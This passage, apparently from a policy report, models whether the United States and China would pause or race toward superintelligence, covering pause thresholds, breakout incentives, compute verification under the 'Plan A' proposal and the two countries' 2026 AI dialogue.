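Even a good signal may fail if A's leaders could change. If *p* is the chance that a restrained A becomes aggressive, B will wait only if

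p ≤ c/L.

If domination would be ten times as bad for B as war, and B is certain that A will gain the lead, B would attack if *p*, the chance that A would then dominate it, was above 10 per cent. If B thought A had only a 30 per cent chance of gaining the lead, it would attack only if *p* was above one third. Patell and Guest think such doubts are realistic and make restraint more feasible.

### When a state would pause out of self-interest

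A state might also stop because it fears the technology. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a single choice between racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and pausing. They assume that if the winner has raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that harms both countries, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers.

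Let *C* be the cost of a catastrophe compared with the value of winning safely, and *W* the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. *P* is a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. Racing against a paused rival improves the odds of winning by a factor of e^b, where *b* is smaller when states are less certain what superintelligence requires. A state should pause if its rival pauses when

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−b))(1 − P) − 1,

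and it should pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^b − 1)(1 − P) − 1.

The table applies these formulas to several cases. Unless the row says otherwise, the winner takes everything and *b* is 1.5.

| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal rivals** | C of at least 1.6 | C of at least 8.9 |
| **Equal rivals, winner's advantage of 0.7** | 0.8 | 5.9 |
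| **Equal rivals, more uncertainty (b = 0.75)** | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| **Leader with an 88% chance of winning** | Always | 1.4 |
| **Laggard with a 12% chance** | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, equal rivals are in a situation like the stag hunt, where each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so. When the rivals are unequal and *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Both pause only when they have more to fear, with *C* above 3.6. They need less trust than equal rivals do, because the laggard can count on the leader to pause anyway.

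This model has no tacit bargaining, because neither state can respond to what the other has done. It does show which states would hold back without any threat of retaliation. Roussel and colleagues suggest, though they have not modelled it, that a pause may be more stable when neither side knows how far ahead or behind it is. A state that knows it is only slightly behind may be tempted to sprint, so better intelligence about a rival's progress could make restraint harder.

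### Whether models of arms races apply to AI

Tacit bargaining works only if a cheat has to face its rival again. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the fear that superintelligence could give the first state to build it a decisive advantage. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much this matters. Suppose a rival retaliates for ever, but a secret buildup has a probability *q* of giving the cheat a permanent lead worth 5 a year. Restraint then holds only if the weight on next year's payoff is at least

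1 / (2(1 − q)).

This is one half when *q* is zero and two thirds when *q* is 25 per cent. When *q* is 50 per cent or more, no government is patient enough. Similarly, in Gan's model, if an unanswered breakout were worth 10 instead of 3.2, the average time to discovery would have to be under 7 months instead of 31.

Writers disagree about how likely such a lead is. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and other writers' view that espionage would soon erase any lead. In Gan's example, a follower secretly overtakes a leader that pauses for 36 months, but still loses the race because the leader reaches the final milestone within four months of resuming. The follower gains from cheating in that case only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

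A second objection is that AI can improve without any visible construction. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that efficiency rises sixfold a year. At that rate, two countries that added no chips for two years could by the end do what would have taken 36 times as many chips at the start. Rendall and colleagues expect such gains to put superintelligence within reach of widely available hardware in the long run. Two states could therefore comply fully with a freeze on data centres and still race to improve their AI.

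By contrast, a rival that needs a large new site for its breakout gives plenty of warning. The twenty months of construction at Horinger are longer than even the 12-month window at the start of Gan's pause. The response rules therefore apply fairly well to large construction projects but badly to research on existing chips.

Shared danger is another reason to expect restraint, since a catastrophe could harm the winner as well as the loser. In Gan's example, lower risk accounts for 0.9 of the 1.5 that each country gains from a mutual pause. But extreme danger can undermine the threat to resume racing, which keeps the pause in place. If the chance of catastrophe in a race rose from 40 to more than 53 per cent, with everything else unchanged, a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to stay paused. The game would become chicken, and the threat would no longer deter cheating.

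In Gan's simulation of the takeoff, the danger of a race is 80 per cent. At that level of risk, the threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the pause can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

The United States and China may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing came almost entirely from American-linked actors. If that is right, the United States could start the race it wants to deter by responding strongly to ordinary Chinese building. But Averch's warning about Soviet missiles also applies here, because a country that is behind may behave in much the same way whether it wants to catch up or to dominate.

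### Tacit restraint and Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a detailed proposal for a verified deal. *AI 2040* presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two countries reach their agreement in 2029. They pause in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each declares its compute, inspectors count the chips, and developers train models only in data centres that the other side can audit. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips from the size of the sites and sales records. The equipment to monitor what the chips are doing would take another one or two years to develop.

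Plan A would also have each side put its new data centres where the other could disable or destroy them if the deal collapsed. A side that cheated would then lose much of the compute it needed to exploit its lead.

Tacit restraint cannot provide either of these things. Two governments could slow construction of large sites and watch each other do it, but they could not check how the other used its existing chips. However, tacit restraint could begin before anyone had developed the equipment or agreed on the rules. It would also avoid inspections, which Coe and Vaynman's work suggests can be a military risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes another verified deal, accepts that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead.

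Plan A would leave untraced 1.5 per cent of the compute running at the end of 2025, or about 240,000 H100-equivalents, three times the capacity of Horinger. The five-year pause is much longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example, or the 31.8 months when monitoring costs half as much. To last that long, the deal would probably need much cheaper monitoring or slower growth in compute.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the ability to detect violations does not explain why either state would keep accepting the deal as their relative power changed. The parties would also have to trust the initial declarations, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. Each government would still have to decide how to respond to an ambiguous finding, so a verified deal would also need a response rule.

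### Steps by Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have taken some joint steps on AI, but these concern communication and nuclear control. In November 2024 they reached an agreement on the use of AI in nuclear command and control. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposes extending the agreement through talks on other military uses.

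In September 2026, after President Xi's state visit to Washington, China and the United States announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. They scheduled the next exchange for November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new arrangements could stop problems from escalating.

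*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced the two countries' talks as a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese government announced them as an "AI" dialogue. The difference may mean nothing, since President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. But a limit on superintelligence would need a definition that both governments understood the same way.

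The September announcements set no limits on chips, data centres or training. The incident channel could still help if the two countries ever tried tacit restraint, because a government could use it to ask about a suspicious site before responding with its own buildup.
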